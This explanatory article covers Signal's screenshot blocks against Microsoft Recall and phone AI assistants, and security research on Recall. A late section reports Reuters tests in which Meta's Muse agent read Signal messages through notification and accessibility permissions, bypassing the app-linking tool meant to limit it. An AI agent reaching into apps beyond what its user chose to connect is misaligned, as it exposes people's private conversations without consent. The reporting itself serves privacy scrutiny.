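# Signal's response to operating-system-level AI, from Microsoft Recall to phone assistants

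## How Microsoft Recall can store a message that was encrypted

Signal is a free messaging app for phones and computers, run by the Signal Foundation, an American nonprofit funded mainly by donations. It uses end-to-end encryption, which means that only the devices of the people in a conversation can decrypt the messages. Those devices are called endpoints, and messages appear on them in readable form. Signal's server is not an endpoint, so the Foundation cannot read its users' chats.

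Since May 2025, Signal has been in a dispute with the makers of operating systems over what happens on users' devices. Microsoft had added a feature called Recall to Windows 11 that regularly saves images of the screen and makes them searchable, and Signal responded by blocking screenshots of its Windows app. In November 2026, it took similar steps against AI assistants on phones. Recall and the phone assistants are both OS-level AI, meaning AI features that are built into the operating system and can read content from other companies' apps.

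### The path of one message

Suppose that Ana writes to Ben from her phone, and that Ben uses Signal on a Windows laptop.

1. Ana's phone encrypts the text with a key that Ben's laptop can also work out and that Signal's server never holds.
2. The phone sends the result to the server, which passes it to the laptop or keeps it until the laptop is online. The server handles a delivery address and a block of unreadable data.
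3. The laptop decrypts the block.
4. The Signal app hands the text to Windows, which draws it on the screen, and Ben reads it.

Encryption protects the message from when it leaves Ana's phone until Ben's laptop decrypts it. Someone who taps the network or takes over the server gets only the unreadable block. That protection has ended by step 4, because Ben has to be able to read the message. A program that copies the picture on Ben's screen can then get the message without a key or an attack on the cryptography, much as a camera over his shoulder would.

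Ana can do little about this. The settings on her phone do not affect Ben's laptop, and Signal does not show her what other software runs there. In a group chat with thirty members, one member's computer running Recall is enough to archive everyone's messages.

### From the screen to a searchable archive

Recall saves an image of the screen, called a snapshot, at intervals for as long as the content differs from the previous snapshot, according to *Manage Recall*, Microsoft's guide for administrators. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025), the post that announced Signal's block against Recall on Windows, gives the interval as every few seconds. An idle screen produces no new snapshots, while scrolling through a chat can produce a series of them. Recall captures the images through the same general Windows screenshot functions that any screen-capture program uses. It doesn't record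 sound or continuous video.

The laptop then makes the picture searchable. Optical character recognition software, which runs on the laptop, extracts the text from the image. A component that Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) calls the semantic index converts images and text into vectors, lists of numbers that are closer together when their meanings are similar. A search can therefore find a message without using its exact words. A separate store keeps each snapshot with the time, the window's title and a record of how long the app was in use.

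To search, Ben opens Recall, confirms his identity and describes what he remembers. Recall compares the description with the index and shows the matching snapshots on a timeline. He can then copy text from a snapshot or send parts of it to another app. If Ana's message was on the screen when Recall took a snapshot, Ben can retrieve it as ordinary text outside Signal.

A Recall snapshot can also remain after the original message is deleted. Windows reserves 25 gigabytes for snapshots on a computer with 256 gigabytes of storage, 75 on one with 512, and 150 on one with a terabyte or more. Unless someone sets a time limit, Recall deletes the oldest snapshots only when that space is full. Signal lets users set messages to disappear after a chosen time, but the timer works inside Signal and does not delete snapshots that Windows has already saved.

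Recall needs a Copilot+ PC, Microsoft's label for computers with a chip that can perform at least 40 trillion AI operations a second. It also needs 16 gigabytes of memory and encrypted storage. *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security red flags* (GeekWire, April 2026) put the share of Windows 11 computers able to run Recall below 10%. Windows removes Recall by default on computers that an employer or school manages.

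### The first version and its unprotected database

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 and planned to release a preview on 18 June. Two days after the announcement, privacy regulators were already questioning the company (Meyer, 2024, *Privacy regulators quiz Microsoft over Windows’ incoming Recall AI feature*).

Security researchers soon ran early copies of Recall, and its storage was the weak point. Recall saved the text it extracted in an SQLite database, a common file format that many programs can open. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) pointed out that malware could now target a single file holding a large amount of valuable information. He quoted a test in which the security researcher Kevin Beaumont ran an off-the-shelf infostealer, a type of malware that copies data and sends it away, on a machine with Recall. Microsoft's security software detected the infostealer, but its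 automatic clean-up took more than ten minutes to start, and by then the infostealer had taken the Recall data.

Alexander Hagenah published a tool named TotalRecall that extracted every window and image Recall had captured. GeekWire quotes him describing the job as "nothing encrypted, no rocket science needed". ITPro's *Third time lucky?* reports that Recall had also saved credit card and social security numbers.

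The finding closest to Signal's concern came from Beaumont, who wrote that Recall would skip copy-protected films but record WhatsApp messages. WhatsApp also uses end-to-end encryption, so this was an example of the gap at step 4. All these tests used software that Microsoft had not yet released, and Beaumont ran Recall on a computer that did not officially support it. The tests are therefore evidence about Recall's design and do not document thefts from real users. The evidence about the design is hard to dispute. Recall was on by default, and any program that could read the user's files could read what Recall saved.

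In June 2024, Microsoft promised to make Recall opt-in, require a biometric sign-in and encrypt the database, according to Engadget's *Microsoft explains how it's tackling security and privacy for Recall*. On 13 June it dropped the planned release and restricted Recall to Windows Insiders, the volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows. It later scheduled that trial for October, according to ITPro's *Windows Recall is launching in October*, but missed the date. Microsoft began the trial on 22 November 2024, announcing it in *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders*. It started the general rollout to Copilot+ PCs in April 2025, and Signal introduced its block a month later.

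### The redesign and Microsoft's case for it

Microsoft changed how Recall stores data before releasing it to the public. The released version encrypts each snapshot with its own key and also encrypts the index. A security chip in the computer, the Trusted Platform Module, protects the keys and ties them to one user's identity in Windows Hello, the system's sign-in by face, fingerprint or PIN. Recall decrypts and searches the data inside a virtualization-based security enclave, a region of memory that even an administrator or the core of Windows cannot read. The enclave releases only what a signed-in user has requested, and the authorization expires after a while.

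Microsoft defends Recall by arguing that the user controls it and that the data stays on the computer. Recall is off until the user turns it on. An administrator can forbid it but cannot start saving snapshots on an employee's behalf or view them. The user can pause Recall, delete snapshots from a single hour or from one app, or uninstall it. David Weston, a Microsoft vice president, told SecurityWeek that people could "remove it completely". Recall saves and analyzes snapshots without an internet connection, and Microsoft states that it does not receive them or share them with third parties or other users of the same computer. The company's own attack team spent months trying to break the design, and an outside firm, which Microsoft does not name, reviewed it separately.

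Microsoft's changes to Recall are a serious answer to the objections raised in 2024. A thief who copies the database from the disk now gets encrypted data. Recall is also now off unless the user turns it on.

Two kinds of filter limit what Recall saves, but this part of the redesign does less to protect chats. The filter for sensitive information is on by default and stops Recall from saving a snapshot when it detects a likely password, national ID number or card number. Most private conversations contain none of these, so the filter would not block a snapshot of a message just because it names a journalist's source or says where two people will meet.

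The other filter is a user exclusion, a system setting that lets a user keep OS-level AI out of a chosen app on one device. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, users can add an app to the exclusion list at any time. If Ben adds Signal, Recall will leave out his chats. But he has to know about the setting and use it, and Ana cannot do this for him. Recall automatically leaves out private windows in supported web browsers.

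In Microsoft's argument, the "user" in control is the owner of the computer. Anyone else in the conversation has not agreed to Recall and usually will not know it is running. App developers also have little say, according to jlund, who writes that the revised version still puts at risk anything displayed in apps like Signal, and that Microsoft launched it without detailed settings that would let developers easily exclude such content.

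According to Microsoft's documentation, users in the European Economic Area can export snapshots to other apps or websites, either once or continuously, with a reminder every 30 days. The export is encrypted and voluntary, but it means that snapshots stay local only by default. The documentation also says that Recall accepts a PIN after setup, in case the face or fingerprint sensor breaks. On a family laptop, someone who knows the PIN may therefore be able to search months of another person's messages. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal blocks Microsoft Recall from recalling* lists shared devices among Recall's risks, along with malware.

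### The 2026 test of the redesigned version

Hagenah returned to Recall in 2026 with a new tool, TotalRecall Reloaded. He found no fault with the encrypted store and wrote that "the vault is solid," a phrase Windows Central used in the title *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not*. He targeted the last stage, when decrypted snapshots leave the enclave so the user can view them.

AIXHost.exe, the program that displays the Recall timeline, lacks the protections that surround the rest of the system. According to Neowin's *Windows 11's controversial Recall is under fire again, while Microsoft denies flaws*, nothing checks the integrity of the code running inside the program, which treats all of that code as trusted. Hagenah's tool inserts its own code there, which requires neither administrator rights nor a flaw in the core of Windows. When the user opens Recall and signs in with Windows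 Hello, the inserted code requests the snapshots and extracted text through the same channel the timeline uses, and it can continue long after the user has finished. The title of TechSpot's *Open source tool decrypts all private data collected* overstates the result, since the tool decrypts nothing by itself and depends on the user's sign-in for most of the data.

It could fetch the most recent cached snapshot, read some details about the database, and delete the entire database, all without a sign-in. If Ben's last snapshot showed a Signal chat, it could fetch that one picture.

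Hagenah reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. On 3 April the company classified it as "not a vulnerability". A spokesperson said that the access he had demonstrated was consistent with the intended protections and crossed no security boundary, and that the time limit on each authorization reduces the harm. The two sides largely agree on the facts but disagree on whether a malicious program running under Ben's account counts as Ben. Microsoft's classification is defensible, because Windows has traditionally given a user's programs wide access to that user's data. It fits less well with Microsoft's 2024 description of the time limit as a restraint on malware that tries to "ride along" with a user's sign-in, as Hagenah's code does. According to GeekWire, he has found further flaws and is withholding the details until Microsoft fixes them.

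The result has limited implications for Signal's users because the attacker must already have a program running on the laptop, and that program could take its own screenshots from then on. Without Recall, new malware would see only the messages the user opens after the infection. Recall's archive also holds what the user read in the weeks or months before, including messages that Signal has since deleted. The published accounts of the test do not describe a trial with Signal chats, but the tool collects snapshots whatever they show, so it would collect any that contain Signal messages. How many chats it would find depends on what Recall had captured.

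### Recall in late 2026

Huculak (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* that Recall still worked the same way in October 2026, taking periodic snapshots on Copilot+ PCs whose owners had turned it on. In January 2026 the journalist Zac Bowden reported that Microsoft was rethinking the feature. According to Huculak, the plan was to develop the idea further, perhaps under another name, because Recall had not delivered the intended experience. When GeekWire asked in April about wider availability, Microsoft pointed to two blog posts from 2024 and 2025.

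Microsoft has been testing a separate app, codenamed Project Pantheon, which was discovered through an unlisted page in its app store. It stores only what the user chooses to save, such as a web page, a file, copied text or a screenshot, and takes no screenshots on its own. Ana's message would therefore be stored only if Ben saved it. It could then be shared more widely than a Recall snapshot, because the tested version can use AI models in the cloud and give other companies' AI tools access to saved material. Huculak found no evidence that Pantheon will replace Recall, and Microsoft had not announced a release.

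## How Signal Desktop keeps its window out of Recall

On 21 May 2025, a year and a day after Microsoft announced Recall, Signal added a setting called Screen security to its Windows app. The setting stops the user's computer from capturing images of Signal's window, and Signal turned it on by default on Windows 11. The user can still read messages in the window, but Recall's snapshots don't contain them.

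Signal developer Joshua Lund wrote the announcement under the username jlund. He explained that Signal added the setting only on Windows because its purpose was to protect chats from Recall. The same method would also be less effective on a Mac. Signal Desktop uses Electron, a toolkit for building apps that run on several operating systems, and according to Electron's documentation, newer Mac programs can capture a window even when its app has turned on the protection.

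### Signal's complaint against Microsoft

"Microsoft has simply given us no other option," Lund wrote. He called the lack of detailed Recall settings for app developers a "glaring omission" and pointed out that Microsoft already kept private browser windows out of Recall by default. He argued that private messengers deserve at least as much caution, because people fall in love, complain and share memories in messaging apps.

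Lund also addressed Microsoft's main defense, that Recall's data stays on the computer. He argued that local processing does not make an AI feature safe, because a local model with enough permissions could scan a person's files and build a profile for targeted advertising. He did not accuse Recall of doing this. He expected AI agents with broad access to a computer to become a greater threat than periodic screenshots, and he asked operating-system makers to give developers an opt-out. He warned that Signal would have to stop supporting Windows if it ever became unsuitable for private apps.

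The claim about "no other option" needs some qualification. Users could already exclude Signal from Recall themselves, and Microsoft had told developers how to keep an app's content out of it. Its guide to using Recall in Windows apps refers them to the existing methods for blocking screen capture, one of which Signal chose. But Signal had no way to block Recall for all its users without also blocking ordinary screenshots.

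### What happens when a program asks for the screen

Signal Desktop sets a capture-exclusion flag on its window, which tells the operating system to leave the window out of screenshots. Signal publishes its source code, so outsiders can check how it does this. *Signal Windows Desktop* (2026), by the security firm IOActive, traces the relevant lines of code.

1. Signal looks up a saved setting named contentProtection. If the user has never changed it, Signal applies a default that depends on the operating system and its version.
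2. Signal passes the result to an Electron function, setContentProtection.
3. Electron calls a Windows function, SetWindowDisplayAffinity, and gives it the identifier of Signal's window and the value WDA_EXCLUDEFROMCAPTURE. Electron's documentation confirms both names.
4. Recall, or any other program that uses the standard capture functions, asks Windows for a picture of the screen.
5. The Desktop Window Manager, the part of Windows that combines all open windows into one image, prepares a copy without Signal's window. The monitor still receives the complete image.

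The Windows function accepts three values, which Microsoft's *SetWindowDisplayAffinity function (winuser.h)* defines. They differ in what a capture contains.

| Value | On the monitor | In a screenshot or snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| WDA_NONE | The window | The window |
| WDA_MONITOR | The window | An empty window, usually a black rectangle |
| WDA_EXCLUDEFROMCAPTURE | The window | Whatever lies behind the window |

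If a user has Signal open on top of a spreadsheet, Recall's snapshot shows the spreadsheet as though Signal were closed, and the text-recognition software has no chat to extract. The value WDA_MONITOR, which Microsoft's guide for Recall gives as its example, would also hide the chat, but the snapshot would contain a black box showing the size and position of the Signal window.

Microsoft's *New ways to do screen capture* (2019) introduced the value that Signal uses. Microsoft designed it for items such as recording buttons, which people may not want in a screen recording, rather than for private messaging. It works from version 2004 of Windows 10, released in 2020. Earlier versions treat it as WDA_MONITOR and produce the black box.

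Accounts differ on what Signal's block leaves in a screenshot. Lund wrote that nothing would appear, but his illustration showed a black rectangle with the words "SIGNAL WAS HERE". SecurityWeek described a blank frame. A bug in the Electron toolkit, introduced by an earlier change, may explain some of the confusion. It made protected windows solid black on Windows, so an app that still used the faulty version would have left a black box. On 9 May, less than two weeks before Signal's announcement, *fix: restore previous Windows screenshotting* (codebytere, 2025) corrected the bug.

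The flag applies to each window separately. IOActive's *The DRM flag that isn't DRM* warns developers that each new dialog or pop-up starts without it, so a screenshot can omit the main window and still show a secret in a dialog or pop-up. This is general advice, and IOActive does not report such a gap in Signal.

### Why "DRM flag" is a misleading name

Lund called the marker a DRM (digital rights management) flag. DRM is technology that restricts copying of films and other protected content, but Lund described Signal's version as DRM "that works for you (not against you)". Freedom of the Press Foundation also told journalists that Signal was using the DRM built into Windows, and compared the effect to trying to take a screenshot of Netflix.

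The name "DRM flag" came from Microsoft. Its guide for administrators discussed remote desktop programs that lack protection against screen capture, in a passage reproduced in Invantive's *Disable Microsoft Recall by default*. Microsoft told the makers of those programs that "this DRM flag" was easy to add and that the window's content would then not appear in Recall or any other screenshot application. Yet Microsoft's reference page for the same function contrasts it with both DRM and security features, and states that "there is no guarantee" it will strictly protect a window's content.

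The reference page is the more accurate of the two. DRM for streamed films can decrypt the video inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the hardware, so Windows never has an image it could pass to a capture program. With Signal's flag, the image of the chat is in ordinary graphics memory, and Windows only leaves it out of the copies it provides. Pressing the Print Screen key gives a similar result with either method, but the two offer very different protection against an attacker.

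Microsoft also warns, in *Enable screen capture protection in Azure Virtual Desktop & Windows 365*, that a related feature for remote desktops is no substitute for DRM. A post on Microsoft's developer blog claimed only that the older WDA_MONITOR value makes copying "a little more difficult", since anyone can photograph the monitor. The function also works only while the Desktop Window Manager is assembling the desktop. IOActive demonstrated that malicious code already running on the computer can switch Signal's protection off without the user noticing.

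The flag is still useful against Recall, because Recall is an ordinary Windows feature that follows the rules for screen capture. IOActive calls Signal's choice defensible for that reason and notes that Signal never presented it as general protection for confidential data. But Signal depends on Microsoft, which makes both Recall and the component that enforces the flag, so the block will last only as long as Microsoft keeps Recall subject to it.

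### Using the setting, and what it costs

Users can turn the protection off in Signal's settings, under Privacy and then Screen security. Signal displays a warning that Windows may capture the app and use the images for features that may not be private, and the user has to confirm. Signal's help page recommends first switching off Recall or adding Signal to Recall's list of excluded apps. Either change in Windows lets people who need screenshots take them while keeping their chats out of Recall.

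By default, every ordinary screenshot of Signal on Windows 11 fails. The block also affects screen sharing, and IOActive's research began when a colleague noticed that Signal's window was missing from a shared screen in a meeting. It also makes it harder for users to save a threatening message as evidence or show a technician why the app is misbehaving. To do either, they have to find the setting that turns off the protection, accept the warning, and remember to turn the protection back on afterward.

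Most people affected by the block cannot run Recall at all. Thurrott's *Signal Windows App Now Protects Conversations From Screenshots by Default* noted that the block also applies on computers outside the Copilot+ range, which make up the great majority of Windows 11 machines. The code that IOActive quotes bases the default on the operating system and its version, so a five-year-old laptop with Windows 11 gets the same restriction as a new Copilot+ PC. Signal could have spared many users by checking for Recall first, if Windows allows an app to do so reliably. The broader rule is simpler, and it also covers computers on which someone enables Recall later.

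Signal turns screen security on by default, which matters most for the other people in a conversation. If Ben uses Signal on Windows 11 and has never heard of Recall, Signal already protects Ana's messages on his laptop, whereas relying on a user exclusion would require him to exclude Signal from Recall himself. Screen security covers only the computer it runs on, so Recall can still capture the chat if anyone in it turns the setting off and lets Recall run.

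### Which assistive tools need a picture of the screen

Lund acknowledged that some accessibility software, such as screen readers and magnifiers, "may not function correctly" with the block on. He objected that people who care about privacy should not have to sacrifice accessibility. Screen readers and magnifiers work differently, so the flag affects them differently.

Signal's flag hides a window from capture, but screen readers should still work for ordinary reading because the flag doesn't affect the separate accessibility interface through which apps describe their text and buttons. A screen reader turns those descriptions into speech or braille, mostly without needing an image of the screen. NVDA, a free screen reader for Windows, has a feature called Screen Curtain that blacks out the display to hide it from bystanders while NVDA continues to read aloud. In *Screen Curtain Issue*,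 a message to an NVDA mailing list, Laasala (2025) reported that screenshots came out black with the curtain on, and asked only that NVDA announce the curtain when someone takes a screenshot, since a blind user might otherwise send a black image without knowing it.

NVDA does depend on screen capture for one command, which runs optical character recognition on an image of the screen to find text that an app has not described, such as the words in a photograph. This command fails under Screen Curtain because the captured image is entirely black, according to PratikP1 (2026), who proposed changing NVDA's code to capture the image with a newer Windows function, Windows Graphics Capture. That would not help with Signal, because the flag removes its window from those images too, according to IOActive. If Ben is blind and Ana sends him a photo of a printed notice, NVDA's text recognition will probably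 find nothing in Signal's window. He can turn Screen security off, or open the photo in another program, where Recall could capture it.

Whether a screen magnifier can enlarge Signal's window depends on how it obtains the picture. A magnifier that works from a captured copy of the screen would receive an image without the window, but one that has Windows enlarge the display directly may avoid this problem.

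The discussions among NVDA's users and developers are about Screen Curtain and include no test of Signal. They support Lund's cautious "may not" but suggest that he was too broad in naming screen readers without qualification. Brave, which makes a privacy-focused web browser, went further and said that Signal's method breaks legitimate accessibility software "like screen-readers". Neither Signal nor Brave named a product that had failed. The likely harm is narrower than Brave's wording implies, but it falls on people who may have no other way to read an image.

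### The narrower signal that browsers can use

Browsers can avoid these drawbacks because Microsoft gives them a way to block Recall without blocking screenshots. When a user opens a private window, the browser calls the function SetInputScope with the value IS_PRIVATE. Recall then skips the window, but Print Screen, screen sharing and text recognition still work. When the user leaves private mode, the browser changes the value back. Microsoft lists Edge, Firefox, Opera and Chrome as supported, along with other recent browsers based on Chromium, the open-source code on which Chrome is built.

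Brave extended this treatment to all browsing in version 1.81, which it publicized in July 2025, by marking every tab as private for Windows. Shivan Kaul Sahib, Brave's vice president for privacy and security, explained the change in *Brave blocks Microsoft Recall by default*. He was particularly concerned that a stored browsing history could expose someone to an abusive partner. Users can allow Recall again in Brave's privacy settings. TechSpot's *Privacy apps Signal, Brave, and AdGuard push back against Windows Recall* (2025) confirmed from Brave's public development page that the company used SetInputScope.

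Sahib credited Signal's block as part of the inspiration and called its use of the flag clever. He also explained that Signal could not do the same thing because Windows does not let apps other than browsers turn off only Recall. According to Microsoft's instructions, the private marking affects Recall only if the app has registered with Windows as a program that opens web addresses (http or https). Signal is a messenger and does not open web pages, so to qualify it would have to misrepresent itself to Windows and rely on Microsoft to tolerate that.

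Brave's example is the strongest support for Lund's complaint. Microsoft had already built a control that blocks only Recall, and Brave showed that an app could apply it to all its content by default. Signal could not use the control because of a rule about which apps qualify. Sahib asked Microsoft to offer it to every developer concerned with privacy.

### Recall controls that Microsoft added for organizations

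Microsoft has since documented further ways to keep other apps' content out of Recall, but it designed them for employers that use data-loss prevention software, which is meant to stop confidential material from leaking. Microsoft's *Recall DLP Provider API* describes how Recall can query this software before it captures a window. Recall sends details of the app, the window and any open file, and the software can allow the capture, allow and log it, warn the user or block it. An administrator chooses the software and sets the policy, so an employer could block the capture of Signal on its staff's computers, but Signal could not use this method to protect its users.

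Microsoft's data-loss prevention product, Purview, gained support for Recall in 2026. According to *MC1269217* (2026), a Microsoft notice to administrators, the rollout began in April and the protection is off until an administrator sets it up. It also requires Microsoft's device-management service, which someone with a home laptop wouldn't normally have.

One of the new controls comes closer to what Signal wanted. Microsoft's *Provide sensitivity labels to Recall with UserActivity ContentInfo* explains how an app can report whether the content on display is sensitive. Sensitive content carries a label from the user's organization, whose policy determines what Recall does. An app can also report that the content's sensitivity is not yet determined, and Recall then blocks capture until the app updates that status. An app that never updated it might stay out of Recall while still allowing screenshots.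 Microsoft presents this state as temporary and as part of an organization's labeling system, so a messenger that used it permanently would be using another workaround. In 2026, IOActive still described the capture-exclusion flag as useful mainly on consumer computers, where apps had no Recall opt-out.

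## What Signal blocks on phones, and the routes that stay open

On 20 November 2026, Signal extended its screen protection from Windows to phones. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, announced the change in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*. The protection targets Apple's Siri AI on iOS 27 and AI assistants on Android, mainly Google's Gemini. Signal blocks screenshots more broadly on iPhones than on Android phones, and it has no block for Macs.

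### How a phone assistant reads the screen

Apple introduced Siri AI in September 2026 with a feature called Onscreen Awareness, which lets the assistant use what another app is showing. Google's equivalent is Intelligent Screen Context, according to *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026), a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group. Klosowski describes screen analysis as one of several ways these assistants can read the contents of apps.

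Suppose Ben has his chat with Ana open on his phone and asks the assistant to add their meeting to his calendar. Without Ben copying or sharing anything, the operating system captures the screen and passes it to the assistant, which finds the time and place and creates the entry. As with Recall, the assistant needs no encryption key.

Recall saves snapshots whether or not Ben ever searches them, while Whittaker describes the phone assistants as capturing the screen to answer questions and carry out requests. An assistant that works this way would capture fewer chats than Recall does, but each capture would still include everything visible on the screen, including messages that have nothing to do with the request.

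Some of this material may leave the phone. Whittaker writes that captured data becomes available to "whatever local database or remote server" the assistant is using at that moment, and that Signal has no control over it from then on. She objects that the companies, not Signal, decide where the data goes. *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data* (Smalley, 2026) paraphrases this as a warning about "random" databases and servers, which makes the companies sound careless about where they send data. Whittaker raises the same objection to confidential computing, in which a server processes data inside a trusted execution environment meant to hide it even from the server's operator, because the provider still determines how much privacy the user gets.

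According to Whittaker, Signal's developers spent months on forensic investigations of Android and iOS because the available documentation did not explain how phone assistants access app data.

### The block on iPhones

On iOS 27, Signal has a new setting called Block Siri AI, which prevents screenshots inside the app. It is on by default, so users only have to update Signal. When Siri AI tries to read the screen, the capture should contain no messages, although the user can still see them.

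The block also stops Ben from taking screenshots himself, though the setting's name doesn't suggest this. To take one of a chat, he has to turn off the protection in Signal's settings, as on Windows. Whittaker warns that while the protection is off, the assistant may be able to read his contacts' messages as well as his own. Apple also lets users set an exclusion for Siri AI, but each iPhone owner has to find and use it.

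On iPhones, Signal depends on Apple much as it depends on Microsoft on Windows. If a later version of Siri AI got its text without capturing the screen, blocking screenshots would no longer stop it from reading chats.

### The conditional block on Android

By default, Signal on Android blocks screenshots only when it detects an AI assistant trying to read its screen, which it can't do on every version of Android. It uses Screen security, a setting that existed long before these assistants. The setting marks Signal's window as secure, so Android leaves it out of screenshots. Users who want a permanent block can turn the setting on themselves.

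An app can detect that an assistant is about to read it when the assistant uses Android's standard interface. When someone calls up an assistant, Android can give it an image of the screen and a structured copy of the text. Android also requests any additional context from the open app, which lets the app detect that an assistant is active. An assistant that read the screen by another method might give no such warning, which may be why Whittaker limits the measure to versions on which detection works.

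Unlike the iPhone version, Android's conditional block lets most people take ordinary screenshots as long as no assistant is trying to read the screen. Whittaker complains that Apple, Google and Microsoft give developers no easy way to keep AI out without "drastic compromises to the core user experience", and Signal found a way to avoid most of that compromise on Android. In return, it accepted the risk that the block will fail if Signal does not detect an assistant in time, which a permanent block does not need to do.

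Some news reports missed the difference between the two systems. Smalley wrote that Signal would by default stop users of Google or Apple operating systems from taking screenshots. That is too broad for Android, where the block depends on an assistant, and for Apple, where it applies to iOS 27 but not to Macs. Starks (2026), in *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to ‘existential threat’*, wrote that Signal would block the operating systems from taking screenshots for their AI features. This describes Signal's aim accurately but omits that iPhone users' own screenshots will also fail.

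### Why Macs have no block

Whittaker says Signal cannot currently offer the protection on macOS because Apple provides no way to restrict AI access there without badly damaging the app for its users. Screen protection also works less well on Macs, according to Electron's documentation, so a block like the one on Windows could stop Mac users from taking screenshots while still letting some AI tools see their chats.

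The gap also affects phone users, because many people link Signal on their phone to a computer. If Ben links his iPhone to his MacBook, Ana's messages appear on both, but Block Siri AI protects only the copy on the iPhone.

### Notifications, and a leak without AI

A screenshot block covers Signal's window, but message text can also leave the app in a notification. When a message arrives, Signal decrypts it on the phone and, if the user allows previews, gives the operating system the sender's name and some of the text. The system can show these on the lock screen while Signal is closed, and it may also store them.

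A 2026 criminal trial in the United States revealed that the FBI had recovered incoming Signal messages from a defendant's iPhone even though the defendant had deleted the app, as 404 Media's *Apple Fixes Bug That Let FBI Extract Deleted Signal Messages* recounts. The copies were in the iPhone's notification database. According to MacRumors' *iOS 26.4.2 Patches Flaw That Let FBI Extract Deleted Signal Messages* (2026), the phone was set to show message content on the lock screen, and the messages had been set to disappear. Signal's timer had removed the app's copies but not those held by iOS.

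The FBI recovered only the messages that other people had sent to the defendant. Privacy Guides' *Apple Releases Patch for the Signal Notification Issue* (2026) quotes the defendant's supporters, who said on their website that the extraction produced no outgoing messages. That fits the method, since a phone shows notifications for messages it receives.

Apple released a fix on 22 April 2026, in iOS 26.4.2 and, for older systems, iOS 18.7.8. Apple wrote in the release notes that "notifications marked for deletion could be unexpectedly retained on the device", according to ACS's *Apple patches bug used to read deleted messages*. 404 Media says the fix was a direct response to its reporting, but ACS notes that Apple had not confirmed what prompted it. Signal had also contacted Apple. heise's *FBI extraction of deleted Signal messages* quotes Whittaker's position that deleted messages should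 never "remain in any operating system database".

The fix makes iOS remove notifications that it should already have removed. iOS still receives the text, so Signal can't control a preview that is still on the lock screen. Ben can prevent this by setting Signal to show notifications without the sender's name or the message. He can also turn off previews for the whole iPhone. Either way, he will have to open Signal to read Ana's message. Techlore, a privacy-advice site, says Android also stores notification text in local databases.

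The FBI case involved no AI, and the investigators needed the phone itself. An assistant with permission to read notifications can get the same text as it arrives, as Reuters showed in November 2026.

### The tests of Meta's Muse

Muse is an AI agent that carries out tasks for its user, such as answering email and booking appointments. Meta launched it in September 2026, and people had downloaded it more than 10 million times by mid-November. Muse is a third-party app, so it is not OS-level AI. It reaches other apps through permissions that the operating system offers and the user grants.

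In *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Reuters, 18 November 2026), Katie Paul reported on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted behavior by Muse. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her, on her personal phone, to answer a Signal message from her sister, though she was sure she had not given it access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones.

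Reuters told staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, about the employee's post and worked with them to reproduce the access. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on different operating systems.

- On an Android phone, Muse retrieved the messages through its permission to read notifications.
- On a Mac laptop, it combined the screenshot tool with an accessibility permission, which is meant for assistive software and lets a program read and operate other apps.
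- On an iPhone, the same requests failed, as Constantin (2026), in *An extreme privacy violation*, also reports.

Meta gives users a tool called Connector for choosing which apps to link to Muse. On both the Android phone and the Mac, Muse bypassed it and used permissions granted during setup. Muse could therefore have read a user's Signal chats even if they had not connected Signal.

The iPhone result probably reflects how tightly iOS separates apps. Apple has traditionally given ordinary iPhone apps no general permission to read other apps' notifications or operate their windows. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) rightly cautions that the result applies to the testers' setup and may not hold on every device or version. It also notes that the tests do not show Muse breaking Signal's encryption. Muse read text that the device had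 already decrypted, although Smalley wrote that it "broke into" Signal conversations.

The tests are good evidence that Muse could read Signal messages on two common platforms. They are weaker evidence about what happened to the employee, because the testers asked for the messages, while she got her reminder without asking. Meta attributed many of the strange messages in the internal posts to hallucination, meaning that the AI made things up. Paul writes that Reuters could not establish whether the bank balances Muse sent to employees were other people's or invented. The reminder might also have been made up and correct by chance, but the colleague's discovery and the Android test make real access more likely.

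### Meta's answer and Apple's changes

Meta's spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that Muse could access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. In *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026), Meta said that Android users must opt in to notification access, an ordinary option for apps that is not specific to Muse. It said Mac users must allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice on a settings screen. Meta also said that its employees use different versions of Muse from the public.

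This conflicts with the employee's finding that notification access was on by default, though the difference in versions may explain the conflict. Even if every user opts in, the permission covers far more than its wording suggests. Someone who lets Muse see notifications so that it can help with deliveries also lets it see messages from Signal, unless Signal hides their content. Whittaker says that setup encourages users to grant these deep permissions, and that agents are using accessibility settings as "a skeleton key". Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does.

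The text may also leave Ben's device, since Meta runs each user's agent in a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud. According to Paul, the company presents this isolation as a protection. It keeps users' agents apart from one another, but the agents still process messages off the user's device.

Apple was already changing the Mac's permissions when Reuters published its report. A columnist for *Inc.* magazine had accused Muse of reading private chats in Apple's Messages app. On 16 November, according to MacRumors' *macOS 27.3 Warns Against Giving AI Apps Full Mac Control* (2026), Apple told developers that a test version of macOS 27.3 would split the Device Control and Data Access setting in two, so that users could see more clearly what they were allowing. *macOS 27.3 gives users more say over what AI agents can access* (Pandey, 2026) describes permissions that users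 grant to AI agents app by app, and stronger warnings before they give a program Full Disk Access, which opens most of the files on a Mac.

App-by-app permissions address much of the problem in the Mac test, because Ben could let an agent manage his calendar without giving it access to Signal. But Signal cannot make that decision for him.

Signal's measures of 20 November would not have changed any of the three Muse results. The Android route used notifications, so it did not need a picture of Signal's window. Signal has no block on the Mac, and the iPhone requests had already failed. Whittaker acknowledges the gap and calls for tools to keep third-party agents such as Muse out of app data.

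### Stored files and other people's devices

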